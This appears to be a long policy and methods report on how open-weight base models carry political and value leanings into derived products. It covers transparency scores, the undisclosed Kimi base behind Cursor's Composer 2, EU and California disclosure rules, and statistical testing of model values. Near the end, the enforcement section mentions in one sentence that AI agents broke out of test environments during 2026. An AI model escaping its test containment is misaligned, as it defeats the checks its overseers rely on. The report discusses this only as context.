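Qwen 3, R1 and Llama 4 each received only one point for the make-up of their data, for disclosure of its total size. None of the three developers adequately disclosed the share of text in each language or from each kind of source. Those shares would help a builder guess where to look for a skew, because several of the Chinese models above used more official framing in Chinese than in English.

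Developers also disclose little about post-training data. One indicator is whether a developer discloses the instructions it gave to the people who produced new training data. These instructions are probably the closest thing to a written record of the values the developer was aiming for. Of the 13 companies, only IBM met all the indicators on how it obtained its data, including this one.

Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results, but only four evaluated risks before release and published the results at launch. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were not among the four.

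The developers did better at describing how a model should behave, but these descriptions don't show how it actually behaves. DeepSeek met three of the four indicators in this area, yet outside researchers needed about 10,000 questions to map R1's censorship. Two of the four indicators also have little to do with values, since they cover whether the developer publishes the default system prompt and whether users can see the model's reasoning.

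None of the Index's 100 indicators specifically covers whether the developer tested for political or moral leanings, so a builder could not learn which way a model leans even from a perfect score. IBM scored 95, the highest total in the Index's history. Its full marks on risk show that it considered and tested some risks, but these may not have included political slant.

The comparison has other limits. All four models have successors. Companies that prepared their own reports tended to score higher, and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not prepare any. That can't fully explain their scores, because Meta submitted a report and scored only slightly better on data. Google's score is for the closed Gemini 2.5, so it doesn't cover Gemma. The comparison also leaves out Moonshot, which introduced Kimi K3 in its launch post by citing the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, attention design and ability to handle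 a million tokens at once.

### Fully open models

The Index covers only companies, so it leaves out some of the models with the most public information. The Allen Institute, a non-profit, publishes every training stage of Olmo 3. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model, Apertus, and released its weights, data and training code, as Mozilla notes.

Full openness lets outsiders answer questions that a model card doesn't. It allowed Vo and colleagues to trace some of Olmo 3's preferences back to pretraining. With most base models, a researcher can find a skew in the finished model but can't tell which stage produced it. Full openness also lets a builder start from an earlier checkpoint if a leaning appeared late in training.

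However, few companies could read a whole pretraining collection, and those that did could not reliably predict from it how the model would answer. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, for example, documents about badly behaved AI made a model safer after post-training. Builders will probably benefit from open data mostly through the researchers who study it, and they will still need to test the model themselves.

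### Composer 2 and its unnamed base

A base model's documentation is useful only to people who know which base they have. A builder can rename a derived model and offer it only through a server, so outsiders cannot inspect the weights. Distillation can hide a model's origins even better, because the student may have a different architecture from its teacher. Technical tests can sometimes identify the base, but a customer needs a reason to run them.

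In March 2026, the coding company Cursor launched Composer 2 and said it had "frontier-level coding intelligence". VentureBeat reported that the announcement didn't mention that Cursor had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A developer known as Fynn found out within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a program that records requests, which showed the model's internal name in plain text. The discovery would probably have taken longer if Cursor had changed that name.

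Moonshot then publicly congratulated Cursor and said, in a statement Willison reproduces, that Cursor had access to Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. So the problem was disclosure, and there is no sign that Cursor used the model without permission.

Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi after users pressed it for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base, and the rest went into Cursor's own training.

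That figure is relevant to how much of the work Cursor did, but it is a poor guide to what Composer 2 inherited. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining on mostly code, a short round of SFT on coding tasks, and reinforcement learning on software problems. Some of the rewards concerned coding style and how the model communicates with developers. The experiments on post-training suggest that leanings persist when later training does not address them. If so, Cursor's training would leave most of Kimi's political leanings in place, however much computing power it used.

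The report also explains how Cursor chose the base. It compared candidates including Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 on three measures:

- how well each predicted the code in Cursor's own codebase
- how much it knew about programming, using questions from tasks in which earlier Composer models had needed to look something up
- how well it could work out the current state of a file after many edits

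Cursor also considered how efficiently each model would run. These criteria all concern coding performance or cost, much like the reasons Harvey gave for using open weights.

A company that adopted Composer 2 on launch day could not have known that published tests of Kimi models, such as CAISI's report of censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking, were relevant. Not knowing this probably makes little difference for a coding assistant, but it could make some. CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a sensitive subject, which is a good reason to run the same check on a product built on another Chinese model.

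A customer that doesn't know a product's base model also can't enforce a ban on models from certain countries or developers, or tell when two products share an upstream developer. A law firm that used Harvey's Tenet for legal work and Composer 2 for software would depend on Moonshot for both, and a skew common to its Kimi models could affect both.

Customers can know a model's base without knowing exactly what its developer added. Cursor built its next model, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5 as well, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional pretraining and fine-tuning data as undisclosed.

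The episode led two committees of the US House of Representatives to open inquiries in April into Cursor's parent company and Airbnb, which had used Qwen for a customer service agent. John Moolenaar, who chairs one of the committees, told Semafor that China's "censorship regime" had trained the models (*House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) covers the committees' November report. Cursor, which SpaceX had bought by then, told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models. It cited "geopolitical risk", according to the passage quoted in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). That wording doesn't mention how the models answer questions.

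### Why developers disclose so little

Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from revealing their training data. This is a serious reason, since Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case, and a list of sources would help the next plaintiff. But the risk of lawsuits does not explain why companies also withhold the mix of languages, since the share of Chinese in the training text does not identify anyone's book.

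Competition is another plausible reason. A detailed data recipe could save a rival months of work, and companies that have spent heavily on computing may want to protect that advantage. IBM discloses nearly everything and still sells its models, but it puts the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, so it has less to protect than a laboratory that spends far more on each model.

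Some companies declined to take part in the Index, and one told Wan and colleagues that this sort of transparency was not appropriate for companies focused on enterprise customers. That is hard to reconcile with the results, because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on enterprises.

Security justifies withholding some details, such as exactly how a company protects its weights from theft. Anthropic and Google both cite security as a reason for not disclosing certain other information. Yet both disclosed enough about their protections against theft to earn the Index's point for that topic, which is about as sensitive as any the Index covers. Wan and colleagues reasonably conclude that disclosure at this level does little or no harm to security.

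None of these reasons applies well to the results of a political or moral test. Publishing the results would not reveal copyrighted sources, a data recipe or a security measure. If a developer worried that later models would train on the questions, it could publish the scores and keep the questions private. Developers are more likely to be deterred by concerns about reputation and liability. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help to sell a model, while reporting risks could invite lawsuits. Critics could also quote a score that showed the model leaning one way. If a Chinese developer published its model's answers about Tiananmen, it would presumably have to either document censorship or admit that the model breaks Chinese rules.

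The case for hiding a base is weaker still when its weights are already public. Naming Kimi K2.5 revealed none of Moonshot's secrets, but it told competitors where Cursor had started and gave customers reason to ask how much of the product was Cursor's own work. VentureBeat noted that Cursor had presented Composer 2 as evidence that it was a serious AI research lab. Naming a Chinese base can also attract political attention, as the House inquiries did. These are commercial disadvantages, but they exist because customers and legislators care what a product is built on. Harvey accepted the same disadvantages five months later, when it named Kimi K3 in its announcement of Tenet.

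## What the law requires developers to disclose

Harvey probably had no legal duty to name Kimi K3. The most detailed disclosure rules for AI developers are in the European Union's AI Act, which applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act requires upstream developers to document how they made a model and what they trained it on, but not which way it leans on contested questions.

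### The duties in Article 53

The Act calls most base models "general-purpose AI models". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters typically takes about that many operations, so the rules cover almost any base model a company would consider. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

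*Article 53* of the Act gives the developer of such a model four main duties:

- keep technical documentation, including the results of evaluations, and give it to the authorities on request
- give builders the information they need to use the model in their own products
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

Under the second duty, which matters most here, developers must give builders information that provides "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The minimum list in *Annex XII* doesn't support counting a strong political leaning as a limitation, though a builder could argue that it is one. The list covers the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, its acceptable use policy, release date, distribution methods, size, architecture, licence, and input and output formats.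 It also covers the tools and software versions needed to use the model, how the model interacts with outside hardware and software, and the data, including its type, its origin and how the developer curated it.

The Act places further duties on developers of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and it requires the developer to evaluate the model and reduce the risks. The definition includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so a severe slant in a very widely used model might qualify. Even then, Annex XII would not entitle builders to the evaluation results.

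### What builders see and what only the authorities see

Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its *Transparency Chapter*, available on the Future of Life Institute's website, comes with a *Model Documentation Form*. The form indicates whether each item is meant for builders, national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules.

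Builders receive the basic facts listed in Annex XII and a description of how the developer cleaned and filtered its data. For the data's origin, the developer only ticks boxes such as "web crawling" or "user data". If the model is a modified version of another general-purpose model, the developer must also name the original model.

Developers have to disclose most of the information that would help a builder predict a skew only to the authorities, and only on request. This includes which subjects, regions and languages the training data covers, how the data was selected and annotated, and any steps taken against bias in it. The authorities can also find out what the model was trained to optimise for and why the developer made its main design choices.

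Even these answers could be vague. The Form's example of a training description mentions a dataset of human preferences used "to align the model with human values", without specifying whose preferences or which values. The Form also has no field for evaluation results, although Article 53 requires developers to include them in the documentation they keep for the authorities.

A builder's best option may be to ask the developer for more information. Developers that sign the Transparency Chapter promise to answer such requests within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. The promise covers information the builder needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to meet its own obligations under the Act. A company making a recruitment tool could reasonably ask whether the developer had tested for political or cultural bias, but the developer would have no results to share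 if it had never run such a test.

### The public summary of training content

The fourth duty is to publish a summary of the training content. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment. The developer lists its large public datasets and the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The developer also describes the languages in the data and names any model on the market that it used to generate synthetic training data.

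The Commission expects copyright holders to use the summary most, but it also mentions builders, who could use it to judge how diverse the data is. For example, a builder could check whether Chinese state media are among the main domains, or whether the developer distilled the model from DeepSeek. The summary would not show how much weight any source had, because the template does not require the exact mix. It also would not show what the developer left out, such as articles about Tiananmen. The developer must describe data that people labelled, but it does not have to publish the instructions it gave them.

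The table compares the items in the Form and the template by how much they would tell a builder about a value skew.

| Information | Who receives it | What it shows about a skew |
|---|---|---|
| Size, licence, formats, hardware and software | Builders | Nothing |
| Intended uses and acceptable use policy | Builders | What users should do with the model, not how it answers |
| Name of the model it was derived from | Builders and the public | Where to look for existing tests |
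| Broad origin of the data and how the developer filtered it | Builders | A weak, indirect clue |
| Main web domains, large public datasets and languages | The public | An indirect clue about which subjects and languages to test |
| Models that generated training data | The public | Which other models may have passed on their leanings |
| Subjects and regions in the data, and steps against bias | Authorities | A stronger clue, but still indirect |
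| What training optimised for, and why | Authorities | What the developer intended |
| Answers to contested questions | Nobody | The skew itself |

The rules therefore require developers to disclose a fair amount about data and almost nothing about behaviour. Data can suggest where to look for a skew in the model, but the experiment by Tice and colleagues showed that it is an unreliable guide to the skew's direction.

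Developers were also slow to publish the summaries. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report that they searched in January 2026 and found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Summaries for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 are not due until August 2027, but the major developers had released updated models after the 2025 date.

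The team found four summaries, all from smaller developers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. Apertus, the Swiss public model, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The Phi-4 document scored 33% and 25%. Its answer to a question about training data was that Microsoft follows the laws on personal information. The scores measure how well a document fills in the template, so even Apertus's high scores are little evidence of the model's values. Still, the summary for Bielik, a Polish model, identified it as a fine-tuned version of Mistral, the kind of information Cursor's customers lacked.

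### The open-source exemption

Developers of open-source models do not have to keep the technical documentation or give builders the information in Annex XII. They still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of their training data. The exemption is based on the view that an open model is already transparent, although the Commission accepts that releasing one does not necessarily reveal much about its training data.

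To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture, use and limitations. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The guidelines rule out licences that forbid commercial use, or that require a separate agreement for particular commercial uses or above a certain number of users.

Kimi K3 probably fails this test, because large companies that offer models as a service need a separate agreement with Moonshot. The exemption also doesn't cover any model with systemic risk. Moonshot would then have to give European builders the full Annex XII information. The developer of a smaller model with a permissive licence would not, though builders could test that model's weights themselves.

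### When a fine-tuner takes on duties of its own

A company that modifies a model can become a provider, the Act's term for the organisation responsible for it. According to the guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines do not list a change in the model's values. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

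Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near that. A common estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens the model trains on. Suppose the base has 8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and a third of this is 2.4 × 10²³.

Suppose a builder fine-tunes all the parameters on 50,000 customer conversations of 1,000 tokens each, and goes through them three times. The model trains on 150 million tokens, which takes about 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 0.001% of the original compute. The builder would need about 33,000 times as much data, or 5 trillion tokens, to reach the threshold.

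If the builder cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ operations for a base model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The second figure, 3.3 × 10²², is about 5% of the compute used to train the base model in this example. An upstream developer's secrecy can therefore lower the threshold at which a builder becomes a provider, but the fine-tuning described here would still use less than 1/4,000 of the compute needed to reach it.

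Harvey used far more computing power, but Tenet probably still falls below the threshold. About 150 processors running nonstop for 60 days, each averaging 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 7.8 × 10²³ operations. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its training probably took more than 10²⁵ operations. On these estimates, Harvey used less than 8% of the computing power used to train Kimi K3.

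Cursor seems to have crossed the threshold. It said that only a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base, so its own training used about three times as much as Moonshot's, or about nine times the threshold. If Cursor's figure follows the Commission's counting method, and Composer 2 counts as general-purpose, Cursor should have published a summary when it first offered the model in the EU. The duty would have covered only Cursor's own modification, but that includes naming the original model, Kimi K2.5.

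For a reader interested in values, this threshold puts the disclosure duty on the wrong companies. A company that trains a base model only lightly has no duty to tell the public anything, though its product will usually keep most of the base's leanings, while a company that does much more training may have to name its base even if it has overwritten more of those leanings. Deliberate changes to values can also fall below the threshold. The fine-tuning that shifted stances in the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, and the late pretraining that Tice and colleagues used to change a model's behaviour, both took well under a third of the original compute.

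The Commission had practical reasons for the threshold, since many European businesses modify existing models. In *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, The Stack quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that a company making a small change should not be "unduly burdened" with all the obligations. The Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

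### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order changes and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

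The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). These priorities make sense after a summer in which AI agents broke out of test environments, but they give little reason to expect early action on skews in models' values.

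Builders who think an upstream developer's documentation falls short can now complain through a channel the AI Office has opened, as 高 (2026) describes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. A builder who received none of the information listed in Annex XII would have a strong case, much stronger than that of a builder who received all of it and later discovered a political slant in the model.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, did not change Article 53. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), it postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and education to December 2027. It also lets companies process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This could help a builder test for a skew, but it does not require builders to do so.

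### California's two laws

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to the public in California to post a summary of the training data online. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, how the datasets serve the system's purpose, the number and types of data points, and when the developer collected the data. It must also state whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Like the EU's summary, it does not cover how the model behaves.

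AB 2013 reaches much further down the supply chain than the EU rules. It defines a developer to include anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use, which includes fine-tuning that materially changes what the system does or how well it does it. The law has no compute threshold and no exemption for open-source models. The builder with 50,000 customer conversations, who has no obligations under Article 53, might therefore have to describe those conversations under California law.

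That description could be useful to a deployer, since past replies to customers can contain a consistent stance. But the law covers the data the developer itself used for training, so a fine-tuner can probably leave out the pretraining text. The fine-tuner also doesn't have to name the base model. The statute sets no penalty of its own, which may weaken it in practice.

SB 53, which took effect on the same day, covers only developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. With each new model, they must publish a report giving its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in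 a single incident. A model's tendency to favour one view of immigration or family duty is far outside that definition. The law doesn't cover a builder that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model, unless the builder's own training passes the threshold.

### Telling customers about the base

Neither California law requires a product maker to tell customers which base model it uses. In the EU, only a company that counts as the provider of a modified model has to name the original publicly. Other product makers must tell people they are dealing with an AI system, but they don't have to say which model it uses. From December 2027, makers of high-risk systems will have to record their use of other companies' pretrained models in their technical documentation, which is for the authorities.

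China comes closer to imposing a general duty. In notices since 2024, the Cyberspace Administration has told the makers of AI apps to display the name and filing number of the registered model they use. Customers learn more from that than they did from Cursor's launch announcement, although a registered model may derive from another one.

A duty to name the base model would be easy to justify elsewhere too. Builders know which model they started from, so complying would take almost no effort, and customers could then find published tests of that model. The EU weighed disclosure against commercial confidentiality and still requires some developers to name the models they modified or distilled from, so the trade-secret objection is weak. The duty should apply regardless of how much computing power the builder used, because products with the least additional training usually inherit the most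 from the base model.

### Should developers have to disclose values?

The main argument for requiring upstream developers to test and disclose a model's leanings is that it avoids repeated work. One developer can run a set of questions once, while thousands of builders would each have to pay for the same tests or go without. The developer also knows what it trained the model to do. The Commission could add such results to Annex XII without a new law, because Article 53 lets it amend the annex as technology develops. But this would not cover exempt open-source models, which make up part of the market where builders most need the information.

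The main objection is that the measurements are not reliable enough. Liu and colleagues found that a result can depend on the order of the answer options. It can also depend on whether the test counts only refusals, as with R1. If the law required a single score, developers could train their models to do well on the test, and builders might trust a good result too much.

A government would also have to decide which questions to ask and what counts as a balanced answer. China already requires companies to test their models against political criteria, with a pass mark of 90%. Those criteria are one source of the censorship that builders want to detect. A democratic government would presumably choose better questions, but a new administration could change them.

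Requiring evidence instead of a score would reduce both problems. A developer could publish the tests it ran on contested questions in each of the model's main languages, with a large sample of the full answers and the instructions it gave raters. There would be no pass mark, and builders could disagree with the developer's interpretation. This would cost more than naming the base model, so it makes sense to start with the largest upstream developers. A developer could still choose flattering questions, which is a reason to let outside researchers add their own.

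## Tests a builder can run before choosing

Few developers publish evidence of how their models answer contested questions, so a builder who wants to know has to test the candidates. The most basic tests cost a few dollars and need only API access, while others need the model's weights or training data.

### What each kind of access allows

With an API that returns only text, a builder can ask contested questions, count the positions in the answers and record refusals. Suppose it puts 550 prompts to a model in three languages and collects five answers to each prompt in each language. At 600 tokens per exchange, that comes to about 5 million tokens, or $3.50 at the average price Menlo Ventures reported for closed models. Writing the prompts and checking the results will cost far more in staff time. The builder can't see any instructions or filters the provider has added, so it is testing the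 provider's whole service.

Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. If a prompt ends by asking for A or B, one request might show 55% for A and 45% for B. From text alone, a builder would need about 100 answers to estimate that split with a standard error of 5 points. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that, at a common setting for randomness, five answers will miss an option with a 10% probability 81% of the time. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) combines probabilities across 242 questionnaire items to score a model on ten basic values. A builder who can get full probabilities from two candidates can also use the mixture-weighted log-ratio to find the words that best distinguish them.

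But commercial APIs rarely return these probabilities, as Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *GYROval*. Probabilities are also sensitive to wording. Shen and colleagues compared the probability of the first token, the probability of the whole answer and the text the model generated, and all three gave unstable results when the prompt style or the option labels changed.

If a model's weights are downloadable, a builder can run it without the provider's filters, keep an exact copy, fine-tune it and examine its internals. A model with 8 billion parameters fits on one data-centre processor, which typically rents for a few dollars an hour. Kimi K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, so running it requires a cluster. A builder can't tell from the weights alone what the model learned from or which training stage produced a leaning.

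Open training data can fill that gap, especially if the developer has also published checkpoints. But few base models come with this, searching trillions of tokens takes specialist skill, and the builder would still have to test the model.

The costs in the table are rough estimates for one candidate.

| Access | What a builder can measure | Cost | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Positions, refusals, and changes with wording or language | Under $100, plus days of staff time | The provider's instructions and filters |
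| Token probabilities | How strongly the model prefers one short answer to another | Usually less than sampling text | How a longer answer would develop |
| Weights | What survives fine-tuning, internal features and ancestry | Tens to hundreds of dollars for a small model, far more for the largest | The training data and the source of a leaning |
| Open training data | Which texts and stages may have produced a leaning | Weeks of specialist work | Behaviour on questions nobody has asked |

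### A practical sequence

A builder with several candidates could work through five steps:

1. Write down the value questions the product will meet.
2. Ask each candidate these questions in several wordings and languages.
3. Compare token probabilities where they are available.
4. Fine-tune each candidate briefly on the same company data.
5. Repeat the measurements.

The best source for the first step is what users type. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) searched 1.77 million real prompts for requests for help with writing about political issues. They replaced the subject of each request with a placeholder, which gave templates such as "write me a poeem about [ISSUE]", spelling mistake included. They then combined 3,916 templates with neutral, positive and negative versions of 212 issues to make 2.49 million test prompts. A builder can do the same on a small scale, for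 example by combining 50 templates with 11 issues to make 550 prompts. A company with no users yet could collect requests from a pilot group.

In the second step, the builder should run the prompts inside the product's own system prompt and ask for the kind of work the product does. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) had models compare countries, for instance on which has the more interesting culture, while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. Changing the task significantly altered Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording the prompt and 5% for changing the randomness setting. A neutral questionnaire may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will behave in a product that writes video scripts.

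The builder should test each model in every language the product will support, because *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that some models express different values in different languages. The builder should also ask each multiple-choice question twice, with the options in opposite orders. In GYROval, a test of cultural values, the secular or more individualist option came second in 91.5% of the questions where the team could automatically identify which option that was. A model that merely preferred second options would therefore appear to hold secular, individualist values. The team's pilot study found no substantial effect of order, but the surviving records don't show how large the pilot was.

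Another model can label the answers if people check a sample. The Llama model that Röttger's team used as a grader almost never confused support with opposition, and most of its errors were about how strong the support or opposition was. A grader from the same family as a candidate might share its leanings, so an unrelated one is safer.

The fourth step should use the same data, training method and settings for every candidate. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 150 million tokens takes about two hours on a processor averaging 10¹⁵ operations a second. A trial run on a few thousand examples would take minutes. Each candidate needs at least two or three runs with different random seeds, because changing the seed alone can shift a score by several points. Most companies do no post-training and can stop after the third step, as long as they test with the finished system prompt and filters.

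### Why test again after fine-tuning

Testing a base model shows how it leans before the builder trains it, but users will get the trained model, and training can change how the candidates rank. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the model that behaved worst before post-training did better afterwards than the one pretrained on ordinary text. A builder who chose between those two by testing them before post-training would have picked the one that ended up behaving worse.

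Training every candidate on the same data also separates the effect of the base from the effect of the data, as it did when Itzhak and colleagues swapped instruction datasets between two models. Suppose a career-advice company finds that candidate A recommends the better-paid job in 70% of cases and candidate B in 55%. If the rates are 72% and 56% after fine-tuning, the difference between the bases remains and the company should take it into account. If both rates are about 80%, the company's own data has raised them, and choosing the other base would not help.

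The first measurement may be meaningless for pretrained checkpoints, since those Liu's team tested nearly always picked the first option. A builder has to give such a model some instruction training before it has a stable preference to measure.

A short training run is a reasonable guide to a longer one with the same recipe, because the largest changes tend to come early, as in the politeness experiments by Murthy and colleagues. It is a weaker guide if the full training adds reinforcement learning or a different kind of data, so the builder should run the same prompts on the finished product.

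### How many prompts are enough

Suppose one candidate supports a proposal in 58% of its answers and another in 50%. If each answers *n* independent prompts once, the standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of the random error in it, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{n} + \frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{n}}$$

With 200 prompts, the standard error is 5 points, so the 8-point gap is about 1.6 standard errors. Two identical models would show a gap at least that large about 11% of the time. With 550 prompts, the standard error falls to 3 points and the same gap is about 2.7 standard errors, which identical models would show less than 1% of the time.

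Prompts are rarely independent, though. Fifty questions about immigration will tend to get similar answers. If the answers to prompts on the same topic have a correlation of ρ and there are *m* prompts per topic, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + \rho\,(m - 1)$$

With 11 topics, 50 prompts on each and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 5.9. The 550 prompts then give about as much information as 93 independent ones, and the gap shrinks from 2.7 standard errors to 1.1. Adding topics helps more than adding prompts on the same topics.

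Giving both models the same prompts can make a difference between them easier to detect. Suppose one gives supportive answers to 116 of 200 prompts (58%) and the other to 100 (50%). If they differ on only 40 prompts, the first model is the supportive one on 28 of them and the second on 12. That gap of 16 is 2.5 standard errors, since the standard error is the square root of 40, or about 6.3. If they differ on 100 prompts, the standard error is 10 and the gap is 1.6 standard errors, about the same as if each model had been given different prompts.

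Repeating a question adds much less information than asking a new one. Didenko and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to each of about 225 questions from each of 20 models, with randomness set to zero. A typical model nearly always repeated itself, so its thousands of answers were worth only about 227 independent ones. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, recommends dozens of samples per question with randomness switched on, which is good advice for measuring how a model's answers to one question are distributed. For estimating an average across many questions, new questions are usually a better use of a builder's money.

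A builder who compares two models on 20 topics should expect about one gap of at least two standard errors by chance. The builder can guard against being misled by naming the most important topics in advance and retesting any surprising gap with new prompts.

### The case against survey-style tests

Larger samples don't help if the result depends on how the question is asked. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested five leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. It reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for the full text of an option instead of its number. Neither change affects a question's meaning, but the average answer often moved by more than the standard deviation between the countries in the surveys, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

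A more practical task gave similar results. The team rewrote job applicants' cover letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and had the models rate which version they preferred. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the preferences on several dimensions, most of all on long-term versus short-term orientation. Telling the model that it was a career coach instead of a hiring manager also changed them on some dimensions.

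The researchers also re-examined a well-known finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. They also found unequal values when the scale had no neutral option, but when it had one, GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair of countries. *Mind the Gap* (2026) suggests that models commonly choose neutral answers when they are available. When 24 models could answer that two values mattered equally or that it depended, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time.

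A model that gives a neutral answer may still have a preference. A forced choice is the more realistic test for a recruitment product that has to rank one applicant above another. A test for an assistant that can reply "it depends" should allow that answer.

Technical settings can matter as much as the wording. Libovický had a Mistral model explain its reasoning before answering survey questions, then compared its answers with those of Americans. When he sampled the model's answers at random, the average squared difference was 0.022, about the same as between two Western countries. When the model always produced its most likely next token, the difference was 0.188, far above the 0.069 between Germany and Iran, the widest gap between countries in his comparison.

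### Replies to Khan and colleagues

Khan and colleagues write that their work does not show such evaluations to be fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers commit to their methods in advance and try to break their own results. Later studies suggest which results a builder can rely on.

Comparisons between models seem more stable than the scores themselves. GYROval asks models to choose between two defensible actions in a short scenario. Across 20 models, the share choosing the secular or individualist option was 80% when they judged someone else's behaviour and 57% when they acted for a user. The models' ranking changed much less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role, but some models in the middle moved 9 to 14 places. A builder can therefore put some trust in a result that places a model at one extreme, but much less in a small difference between two models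 in the middle. GYROval did not test rewording, which was a large part of the original criticism.

Models' concrete decisions may also be steadier than their questionnaire answers. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the prompt changed scores on a standard values questionnaire by an average of 9.3%, compared with 2.5% for decisions in everyday scenarios. Röttger and colleagues found that every model they tested took a consistent position on at least 70% of issues across a thousand realistic writing requests. A neutral position counted as consistent, so the models were not necessarily slanted on all of those issues.

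Questionnaires are also a weak guide to what a model does. Shen and colleagues found that values measured with survey questions correlated only weakly with how the same models rated actions in related situations. This is another reason to test with the product's own tasks.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, offer a way to find out which questions are worth keeping. For each model and question, they add the spread of answers across repeated runs to the spread across rewordings, then divide by the spread between models:

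$$\text{noise-to-signal ratio} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{models}}}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the noise exceeds the differences the question is supposed to measure. This happened in 49 of 117 model-question pairs. The broad pattern was more consistent, since every model that answered enough questions leaned towards the self-expression values typical of Western countries. A builder can calculate the same ratio for its own questions and drop or rewrite those that score above 1. But the ratio will also be high if all the candidates share a strong leaning, so the builder should check the average answer before discarding a question.

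### Comparing models from the inside

Every test so far requires someone to think of the question first. Model diffing instead looks for differences between the internal workings of two models, without a list of topics to check. The builder needs the weights of both models.

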